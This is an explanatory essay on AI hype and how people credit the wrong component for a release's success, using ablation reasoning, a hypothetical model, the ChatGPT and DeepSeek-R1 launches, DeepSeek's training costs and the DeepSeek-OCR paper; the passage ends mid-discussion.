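# Hype around new AI components and how the public misreads what makes a model exciting

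## What is released, what people see, and what counts as hype

Hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly, attention and expectation beyond what the evidence supports. It often centers on a component, meaning one separable part of an AI system, such as the unit that converts a picture into numbers, a step in training, or a loop that makes the system revise its answer. Companies usually release products that combine many components, so users, journalists and investors have to guess which one deserves the credit. If they guess wrong, they make a misattribution, which means crediting an effect, such as a high test score or a wave of public enthusiasm, to the wrong cause.

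People may credit a clever new design with a gain that came from somewhere else, or dismiss a real advance because its advertising was false. To avoid these errors, they need some knowledge of what a release contains and how engineers test its parts.

### The parts of a release

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the outputs improve. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts describe the stages of development. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model, for instance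 with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Then they combine the model with other software, release the resulting system and keep updating it.

The same experts distinguish between a model and a system, which people confuse in everyday speech. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. When someone says that ChatGPT has got better at answering questions about the news, the cause may be new weights or a search engine that OpenAI connected to the old ones.

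The table breaks down a hypothetical company's release of Larch 2, the successor to its model Larch 1. In the table, "test setup" means the prompts, tools, memory and retries around a model when someone tests or uses it. Engineers often call this a harness.

| Part | What it is in Larch 2 | What an ordinary user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the plan of the network) | The transformer, the plan that most leading models share, plus a new memory layer that keeps a shortened record of earlier text | Nothing directly; perhaps quicker answers about long documents |
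| Training data | More textbooks, fewer duplicate web pages | Nothing, beyond guesses from what the model gets right |
| Computing power | Twice the chip-hours of Larch 1 in training | Waiting time, which depends on computing power at the time of use |
| Post-training | Extra reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers | Tone, refusals and working style, but not their cause |
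| Test setup | A calculator and eight attempts per question, with the most common answer counted | Nothing; the company's chart gives only the score |
| Interface (the means of giving input and seeing output) | A panel beside the chat where a draft changes as the user talks | All of it |
| Price | Free for three months | All of it |
| Publicity | A launch film about "a model that remembers" | Whatever reaches the user |

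Users can directly see a model's interface, price and publicity, none of which is in the weights. They see everything else only through the model's behaviour, where the effects of different parts are mixed together. Outsiders with technical training do not always know much more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers build and test most of the advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

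The relative importance of the hidden parts has also changed. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training. The experts find that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A model can use that power to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before its final answer. The experts give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, gets ground up and then drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube", while a model with one considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. People who assume that a better model must be bigger will misjudge releases that improve in this way.

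### How engineers test a part

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is often a piece of a word, so a model might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". The model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far and predicts the next. More tokens generally mean more computing, so a component that uses fewer of them can matter a good deal even if no answer improves.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading models above 90% on it, but that score covers only those questions and one test setup. Systems often do better on tests than in real use, which the report calls an "evaluation gap". One cause is contamination, where the training data include the test questions.

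Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for another, typically more complex, model. Suppose 94% of the messages reaching an email filter are legitimate. A filter that lets everything through is right 94% of the time, so a new filter that sorts 95% of messages correctly improves on that baseline by only one percentage point.

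Engineers test whether a component matters by running an ablation, which means they remove or replace that component, keep the rest fixed and measure again. In Google's example, a model uses ten pieces of information about each case and reaches 88% precision, meaning that 88% of its positive answers are correct. The engineer then retrains it without one of the ten. If precision falls to 55%, the missing piece was probably important, and if precision stays at 88%, the piece probably wasn't. The same method can also test a whole subsystem or a step in preparing the data.

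The fair test of two complete designs is a matched comparison, in which both get the same data, computing budget and tuning effort. Larch 2 was trained with twice the computing power of Larch 1, so any lead over Larch 1 could come from the extra computing power, whatever the launch film suggests about memory.

### Three questions about one release

People who discuss a release like Larch 2 tend to conflate what is technically new in it, what raised its score and what made people excited. Each question needs different evidence. Whether the memory layer is new depends on whether anyone has built one like it before. Finding out what raised the score requires ablations and matched comparisons. Finding out what excited people requires evidence of what they shared, wrote and used, and ideally an experiment that gives some of them the old model behind the new interface.

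Suppose Larch 1 scored 62% on a mathematics benchmark, with one attempt per question and no calculator. The company announces 78% for Larch 2, which had a calculator and eight attempts per question. Outside engineers then get permission to modify Larch 2. When they retrain it without the memory layer, it scores 77%, a difference small enough to be chance on a short test. With the old post-training, it scores 74%. They then restore everything but allow only one attempt and no calculator, and the score drops to 66%. When they give Larch 1 the calculator and eight attempts, its score rises from 62% to 74%.

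Twelve of the sixteen points therefore come from the test setup. The three separate drops add up to seventeen rather than sixteen because components interact, so the drops from removing them one at a time need not sum to the total gain.

The video clips that spread in the first week show people dictating a letter and watching the panel rewrite it. The company could have attached that panel to Larch 1. The new component is the memory layer, but the calculator and retries account for most of the score, and the panel caused the excitement. A newspaper would be wrong to credit the memory layer with either.

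Sceptics can also misjudge Larch 2 if they dismiss it because the panel is ordinary web programming and the score comes mostly from retries. The memory layer might halve the cost of reading a long contract, and a benchmark of short mathematics questions could not have detected that.

### Definitions of hype

Whether the fuss over Larch 2 counts as hype depends on the definition. *Notes on Hype*, by the media scholar Devon Powers (2012), defines hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" and adds that it results in a crisis of value, in which the promotion has raised hopes that its object cannot meet. Powers counts advertisements and press releases as promotion, but also viral campaigns and messages that merely look promotional, so a delighted user's clip of the Larch panel would qualify. She also takes value to include reputation and attention as well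 as money. One of her cases is the Black Kids, a band that major music publications praised in 2007, when it had four recorded songs and no record contract. The band soon met a backlash for being half-formed.

This definition describes how hype spreads, and it can apply even when nobody has said anything false. But it does not test whether the claims were sound, and because it includes the crisis, an observer may have to wait for disappointment before calling something hype. Powers also discusses a more neutral tradition, in which Peter Vasterman defines a "media-hype" as a self-reinforcing wave of news that one event sets off, without condemning it in advance. She doubts that this neutrality holds up, since a researcher still has to judge which stories belong to the wave. In her view, calling something hype already makes an argument about what other people believe.

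*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Savannah Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Such support requires reproducible research, results that hold outside the original experiment, and precise wording. A high score on MMLU, for example, supports the statement that a model scores highly on MMLU, but not the statement that it understands language. By the same standard, the company may say that Larch 2 scores 78% with a calculator and eight attempts, but the claim that "the memory layer raised the score by sixteen points" is hype.

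Thais's definition is the most useful of these for catching misattribution, but it leaves out the audience. Under it, an unsupported sentence in a press release that nobody reads is hype, while a craze for the Larch panel in which nobody makes an unsupported claim is not. Whether a claim counts as hype also depends on when it is made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems as answering PhD-level science questions as well as subject experts do, and notes that systems could not reliably do so when ChatGPT launched in 2022. The same claim would have been unsupported in 2022 but supported by 2026.

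Jascha Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, adds emotion and opportunism to Powers's account of hype. Hype becomes a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an attractive but exaggerated and implausible promise of rising value. Bareis calls the people who drive it "hypers" and says they do not care whether their claims are true, an attitude that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit" and that is not exactly lying. Bareis also argues, against Powers, that hype does not simply end in a loss of value, because somebody always profits. The disagreement looks smaller on a close reading, since Powers wrote of a "crisis", not a loss, and accepts that people can use hype to enhance a reputation.

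Bareis's definition helps explain motives but covers fewer cases. It fits a chief executive who promises a golden age to raise money. It fits less well when engineers sincerely overrate their own memory layer or users repeat a misunderstanding with nothing to gain from it.

Promises that nobody can check yet are a further difficulty. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future date. If the makers of Larch 2 call it a step towards a machine that can do all human intellectual work, no benchmark can settle the claim now, and the disappointment that Powers's definition requires may never arrive at any particular moment.

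The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) argues in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* that a true claim can be hype, because leaving out facts can exaggerate. Her example is news coverage of injections of platelet-rich plasma, a blood product, for sports injuries. Most of the stories did not claim scientific evidence that the injections worked. They reported that elite athletes used them and left out that trials had found no benefit for many such injuries, so readers could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate sentences. "Larch 2 scores 78%, up from 62%" misleads in the same way if the company doesn't mention the calculator.

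The other definitions differ on whether a true claim can be hype. For Powers, it doesn't matter whether the claim is true. For Thais, a precise and well-supported claim cannot be hype, but a true claim that nobody has tested can be. Bareis requires exaggeration, so a true sentence would count only as part of a larger, exaggerated story.

Intemann limits the definition of hype in two ways. First, hype exaggerates benefits, while exaggerating risks is alarmism. Second, because science always goes somewhat beyond its evidence, exaggeration counts as hype only when it is inappropriate. Deciding whether it is requires a judgement about what the audience needs and how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. For example, expert reviewers of a grant application can discount an optimistic forecast more easily than a patient reading a newspaper can. No formula can replace that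 judgement, and careful people may disagree about borderline cases.

From here on, hype means attention and expectation that go beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. This definition keeps Powers's interest in the audience and Thais's demand for evidence, and it follows Intemann in counting what people will reasonably infer from a statement as well as what it literally says. Hype does not require a bad motive or a later collapse like the one in the hype cycle, the research firm Gartner's curve of rising, falling and partly recovering expectations. Popularity alone is not hype. If people like the Larch panel because it makes letters easier to write, and expect no more of it than that, the panel is simply popular. But if people credit the memory layer with sixteen points on a mathematics test, that is hype, even if the layer turns out to be the most valuable part of the release.

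## Interface choices credited to the model: ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both quickly drew worldwide attention. After each release, people who build such models argued that much of the excitement came from the interface and that the technical advance was smaller or lay elsewhere. The evidence mostly supports this for ChatGPT. It is weaker for R1, because there are at least six competing explanations and the dates of earlier releases help distinguish between only some of them. In both cases the developers had also trained the model to suit its interface, so crediting the interface alone is too simple.

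### ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) was open about how little had changed inside the model. It described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on more specific examples.

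The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also came from InstructGPT. People rank several of a model's answers to the same message, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI mainly changed the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue.

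Three months after ChatGPT's release, four of the people who built it spoke to MIT Technology Review for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said the model's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, but it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers call a model from their own software. OpenAI had not pitched those earlier versions to the public.

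Neither of them gave scores, so the evidence here is only their testimony. But OpenAI had little to gain by playing down its most famous product, and the launch post is consistent with their account.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become a sensation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as an early demo and wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". Management had decided to shelve the chatbot in autumn 2022 but changed its mind. A million people signed up within five days of its release.

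If Schulman and Leike are right, most of ChatGPT's ability had been on sale to programmers since around the start of 2022. The sudden wave of interest that November was not hype in itself, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that AI had suddenly become much more capable.

Besides adding a chat window, OpenAI had changed the model's weights. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, but that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman said that the model was better at inferring what a user wanted.

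OpenAI's launch post compared both models' answers to a request about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that the models could differ in this way but not how often they did. Still, a multiple-choice test would probably miss a difference like this, so two models with similar benchmark scores may not be equally good to talk to.

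The chat window and the conversational training also depend on each other. Suppose a user asks for a letter and then types "shorter, and less formal". The window has to pass the earlier exchange to the model, and the model has to treat the new message as a request to revise the letter. A model trained mostly on single instructions may do this badly. Without the window, though, people who can't write the code to reach the model get no benefit from its conversational training, however good it is.

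Earlier releases suggest that neither the chat interface nor the model would have been enough alone. Fedus said there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that "the odds were stacked against us", so a chat window did not guarantee success. Similar models had been available through the API for months, so a capable model did not guarantee it either. OpenAI changed the training data, interface, price and audience together, so the contribution of each can't be determined from the launch. An ablation-style experiment would have offered InstructGPT on the same free chat page. Leike told Heaven that the team did not know what was driving the virality.

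Wider access was also an advance in itself, because when only programmers can use a capability, most of its possible uses and many of its faults go undiscovered. OpenAI released the free preview partly to collect feedback on problems it did not yet know about. An interface can also affect the weights of later models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that what the company was seeing from users fed into future models.

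### DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1

The DeepSeek case involves three models, and the public mostly heard about the last. The company released the first, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts", a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

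V3 also saves memory on long texts by compressing the key-value cache, where a transformer stores information about earlier tokens. During training, the engineers saved resources by using low-precision numbers for much of the arithmetic and having chips exchange data while they were calculating. Users couldn't see any of this when they typed a question into a chat box.

The second model, R1-Zero, was an experiment that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from V3-Base, the version of V3 before any post-training, and gave it questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded the correct ones, and also rewarded the model for placing its chain of thought between set markers. The researchers then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

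advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, ignoring the reward for formatting. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason.

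On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. Because the starting model stayed the same, this is much better evidence of what reinforcement learning did than a comparison between two companies' products. However, some of the gain depended on having room for longer answers, since accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

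R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the third model, R1, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with a reward for staying in one language. Next, DeepSeek did another round of fine-tuning, which also covered writing and general questions, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

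### Which of the three was the advance?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1's release became front-page news, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was "the real innovation" and should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He singled out V3's handling of the key-value cache and its mixture of experts. He considered R1 much less interesting as engineering because it added a stage of reinforcement learning and essentially replicated o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024.

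Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, so he had two reasons to present R1 as unremarkable. But the research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about V3 in its analysis of how DeepSeek trained R1, judging that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

The advantage formula helps explain why. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. The base model therefore has to produce some right answers for reinforcement learning to amplify. As a rough illustration, a model with a 15.6% chance of solving each problem per attempt will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 93% of the time. With a 1% chance, it will do so only about 15% of the time.

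ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because R1-Zero had removed the "human bottleneck". If a model can learn to reason without worked examples from people, the supply of those examples no longer limits progress.

A reader can accept both ARC Prize's judgement and Amodei's, because they compared different models. Amodei compared V3 with R1, mainly as feats of engineering, and did not discuss R1-Zero by name. ARC Prize compared R1-Zero with R1 as evidence about where research could go next. On either judgement, R1 was not the most important of the three models, although it made the news.

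The credit is also harder to divide because DeepSeek trained the chat version of V3 on reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains. People who tried V3 in December 2024 were already using some of the work behind R1, so "V3 without R1" describes the base model better than the chatbot.

### What the $5.6 million covers

Much of the news coverage in January 2025 was about cost. DeepSeek had calculated V3's training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800 graphics processing units (GPUs). Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for all 14.8 trillion tokens.

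The company published the cost of R1 only later in 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The table puts the two calculations together.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
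| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The whole sequence, from the base model to R1, cost about $5.87 million, and the work on R1 accounted for 5% of that. The $294,000 sometimes quoted as the price of building R1 excludes the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this sum came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

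DeepSeek also stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Epoch AI notes that its own estimates, which also cover only the hardware time of the training runs, leave out staff and administrative costs as well. Because the $2 is an assumed rental price, the V3 total does not show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips. The published breakdown of the R1 figure similarly has no entry for the researchers' first tests of their method, which used a smaller model and different chips.

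Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of V3, but Epoch AI found this implausible. From the number of active weights and training tokens, it estimated that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. To do that many in the reported time, the chips would have had to run at about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed. A figure close to 100% would have been good reason to doubt DeepSeek, but 23% is unremarkable. Epoch AI even thought the reported number of GPU-hours was somewhat high for a model of this design.

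The more serious problem was that people compared the $6 million figure for training V3 with the billions that US companies spend on chips, research, failed attempts and much else. Amodei accepted the figure but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for that sum "what cost US AI companies billions". He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is a large saving but far less than a factor of several hundred. Amodei also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If those reports are right, the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

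Amodei also argued that V3 was only an expected point on a long-running trend. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the previous year's American ones should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, a gap Amodei equated to a factor of two in training cost, so a model that cost eight times less would have been on trend.

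The conclusion depends on both of those factors, which are Amodei's guesses. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms brought only a 1.68-fold improvement each year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend if it cost eight times less. But the older number excludes gains from hardware, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since. The claim that V3 was a normal step is plausible, though less certain than the claim that people were comparing the wrong sums.

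### The fall in Nvidia's share price

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. According to the Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, the previous record was Nvidia's own loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. AFP linked the sell-off to the arrival of a "low-cost Chinese generative AI model" in a report that Fortune published as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025).

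Most AI companies use Nvidia's chips, and the worry was that they might buy fewer if a good model needed far fewer of them. Investing.com reported in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) that R1 had cast doubt on heavy recent spending on AI infrastructure. Nvidia called DeepSeek's work an "excellent AI advancement".

Amodei called the fall "baffling". He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models, and because better models are worth so much, total spending keeps rising.

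Nvidia's share price later recovered and rose much higher. A 17% loss of $589 billion implies that the company was worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall and $2.9 trillion after it. By July 2026, a Fortune headline called it "a nearly $5 trillion company". The recovery fits Amodei's argument, but it doesn't prove that the sellers were foolish, because a great deal happened in those eighteen months that investors in January 2025 could not have known.

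The timing of the fall is odd. The $5.576 million figure had been public since December, so if the training cost alone had been enough to alarm investors, they had about a month to react. Either they had not noticed the figure, or something about R1 made it seem newly important.

### Visible reasoning

In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei wrote that he suspected R1 attracted so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought, whereas o1 showed only the final answer. He called this "a user interface choice" unrelated to the model itself.

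Other models showed users their reasoning before R1 did. On 20 November 2024, two months before R1, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website and advertised its "Transparent thought process in real-time". The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* highlighted this difference from OpenAI, which it said showed only a summary of the reasoning. Maginative reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google released in December, also displayed its full reasoning.

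So visible reasoning was not enough to cause a sensation, though these earlier cases are imperfect comparisons. R1-Lite-Preview was a smaller model on a different base, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article on R1. Google offered its model through AI Studio and its API, which are mainly tools for developers. R1 may well have been the first model whose reasoning many ordinary people watched, and Amodei's explanation could still be correct in that form.

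The other half of the footnote is only partly right. Displaying the chain of thought was an interface choice, since DeepSeek could have hidden it without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI could have shown o1's. But DeepSeek had also changed the weights through considerable work to make the text worth displaying.

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the researchers had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. They then used a language model to rewrite more examples in the same way, and had people check the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers describe their motive as "primarily product-driven", since users find this kind of reasoning more intuitive and engaging.

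DeepSeek rewarded its model for staying in one language and was willing to give up a little performance to do so. When its researchers tested the reward on a smaller model, it kept the text consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

The researchers also warned that the style might lead users to trust the model too much. They wrote that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects their own engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. A user who concludes from "Hmm, let me think about this" that R1 has an inner voice is crediting the model with phrasing that DeepSeek's annotators helped write.

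It would be wrong to dismiss all of the visible reasoning as decoration, however. R1-Zero had no such examples to copy, and its use of words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" still rose five- to sevenfold during training as its accuracy improved. The habit of going back over an answer grew under reinforcement learning, and the chatty first-person manner came largely from the later rewriting. Users of R1 saw the two together and had no way of telling them apart. (People confused the model and the interface in the opposite direction with DeepSeek-OCR, where they took a change inside a model for a new way of using computers.)

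A company that displays its model's full chains of thought also gives its rivals training material. Epoch AI points out that a limited amount of fine-tuning on such text is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner. This may explain why OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought hidden.

### What the timing can settle

Possible reasons for the excitement over R1 include its training method, its low cost, its open weights (which anyone can download), its free app, its Chinese origin and its visible reasoning. Each had some precedent in the months before R1's release. If a feature was already public and no comparable burst of attention followed, it probably wasn't enough by itself to cause the excitement.

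| Explanation | Earlier example | What was different about R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek published its method and the R1-Zero results |
| Low training cost | V3 report, December 2024 | The cheap base now supported a rival to o1 |
| Open weights | V3, December 2024 | These were the weights of a reasoning model |
| Free app | R1-Lite-Preview on DeepSeek's chat website, November 2024 | A stronger model, and a phone app is easier to reach than a website |
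| Chinese origin | R1-Lite-Preview and V3 | Scores close to those of the full o1 |
| Visible chain of thought | R1-Lite-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | A much larger audience |

Specialists had noticed several of these features at once. In a forum post about R1-Lite-Preview, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, the writer said they had believed that Chinese companies were at least a year behind the leaders and now did not know what to think. Two months later, many more people had the same reaction.

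Strong results do not guarantee public attention. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and 88% with more computing power. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, considered this a major event and complained that the mainstream press had largely missed it. ARC Prize is not a neutral judge of how much coverage the result deserved, but DeepSeek-R1 drew far more attention the following month.

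We can't use the timing to separate the effects of features that arrived together. On 20 January, people got a model with scores close to o1's, the right to download and modify it, a paper explaining how DeepSeek had made it, and a much lower price. The combination was new, though most of its parts were not. Perhaps low cost mattered only once the model could match o1, or Chinese origin only once the gap with American companies had become so small. Such explanations fit the dates as well as any single cause does.

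R1's low price was new, and people could easily mistake it for a property of the model. Epoch AI compared the developer rates of $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for o1, a ratio of about 27. It attributed most of the difference to profit margins, with DeepSeek charging close to its running costs and OpenAI charging far more than its own. If so, a developer who concluded from the price that R1 was 27 times more efficient than o1 was crediting the model for what was mostly a business decision.

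A second weakness of the timing argument is that the V3 training cost, though already public, may not have been widely known. Even after R1's release, a week passed before Nvidia's shares collapsed. Most investors may have learned the V3 figure only when R1 gave journalists a reason to look it up. In that case, the training cost would still explain much of the collapse, with R1 as the trigger. The dates show only that publishing the figure was not enough to cause an immediate reaction.

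Different groups may also have been excited by different things. The fall in Nvidia's shares is some evidence of what investors feared for chip sales, but almost no evidence of whether people liked watching a model think. Scientific American reported that by the time of the Nature paper, developers had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, making it the most popular open-weight model there. That suggests the open weights mattered a great deal to developers, though people who only used the app didn't need them.

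A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question about visible reasoning. A company would give randomly chosen users the same model at the same price, but show the chain of thought to only half of them. It could compare how often each group came back, how many answers they shared, and how capable they thought the model was. Without such a result, the claim in Amodei's footnote remains a suspicion, as he himself described it.

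## A change inside the model read as a new interface: DeepSeek-OCR

In October 2025, nine months after R1, DeepSeek released a small model that reads images of documents. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into text that a computer can search and edit. But *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) has a larger aim. It tests whether a language model can hold a long text with less computation as a picture than as text, an idea known as optical compression.

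Some readers thought this proposal about a model's internal format meant that people would send chatbots pictures instead of typing. Researchers have since tested the technical idea, with mixed results.

### How a picture can need fewer tokens than its text

A language model first converts each text token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A vision token is also a vector, but it represents a patch of an image. Text tokens must come from a fixed set of word pieces, about 129,000 in DeepSeek-OCR, but vision tokens don't have this restriction, so one vision token can in principle hold the content of several words.

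For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the process has five steps:

1. A program draws the text as an image, or somebody scans a printed page.
2. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
3. A small network compares each patch mostly with its neighbours. A compressor then reduces the 4,096 patches sixteenfold, to 256 vision tokens.
4. A larger network compares all 256 vision tokens with one another, so that each can take account of the whole page.
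5. The decoder, a language model with 3 billion weights, reads the vision tokens and writes out the text, one text token at a time.

Comparing all 4,096 patches with one another would take a lot of memory, so the engineers put the compressor before the network that makes those comparisons. They also trained the model on several image sizes. The same page takes 100 vision tokens at 640 by 640 pixels and 64 at 512 by 512.

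Wei and colleagues tested these two smaller sizes on 100 English pages. They summarise the results as about 97% precision at up to ten text tokens per vision token, and about 60% at twenty. The table shows some of the measurements, with text tokens per vision token in brackets.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages tested | Precision with 100 vision tokens | Precision with 64 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
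| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7) | 96.5% (10.5) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7) | 85.9% (15.1) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 91.5% (10.6) | 79.3% (16.5) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6) | 59.1% (19.7) |

The 60% figure comes from just four pages. Precision also depends on more than the compression ratio. At about 10.5 text tokens per vision token, the model got 96.5% on short pages but 91.5% on longer ones, perhaps because longer documents have more complicated layouts.

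### Which costs fall and which remain

Suppose a conversation has grown to 10,000 text tokens, and a program turns it into 1,000 vision tokens. In the step called attention, a transformer compares tokens with one another. With 10,000 tokens there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs, and with 1,000 there are 1 million, so attention compares 100 times fewer pairs. (Many models compare each token only with earlier ones. That halves both numbers and leaves the ratio the same.)

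The total computation falls by much less. Most of the decoder's other arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it falls tenfold, as does the memory for the key-value cache. A program also has to draw the pages and run the encoder. Ten pages at 640 by 640 pixels contain 16,000 patches, more than the original text had tokens, although the network that processes them is small. The model still has to write its answer one text token at a time.

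The method also loses some accuracy. At 97% precision, roughly 300 of the 10,000 tokens come back wrong. Even one error matters a lot if it changes a digit in an account number, though wrong commas hardly matter.

Wei and colleagues suggested storing the older part of a conversation as images and shrinking the images as they age, so old text gradually blurs, a little like human forgetting. They did not test this. Their experiments measured whether the model could copy out a page, not whether it could use the page to answer a question or continue a conversation. They acknowledged that "OCR alone is insufficient to fully validate true context optical compression" and left the other tests for later.

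### From the paper to pictures instead of typing

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a cofounder of OpenAI, posted about the paper on X on 20 October. He thought DeepSeek-OCR was a good OCR model, "maybe a bit worse than dots", a competitor, but he was more interested in a question about large language models (LLMs), "whether pixels are better inputs to LLMs than text". He suggested that maybe "all inputs to LLMs should only ever be images", and that even someone with plain text might prefer to render it as an image.

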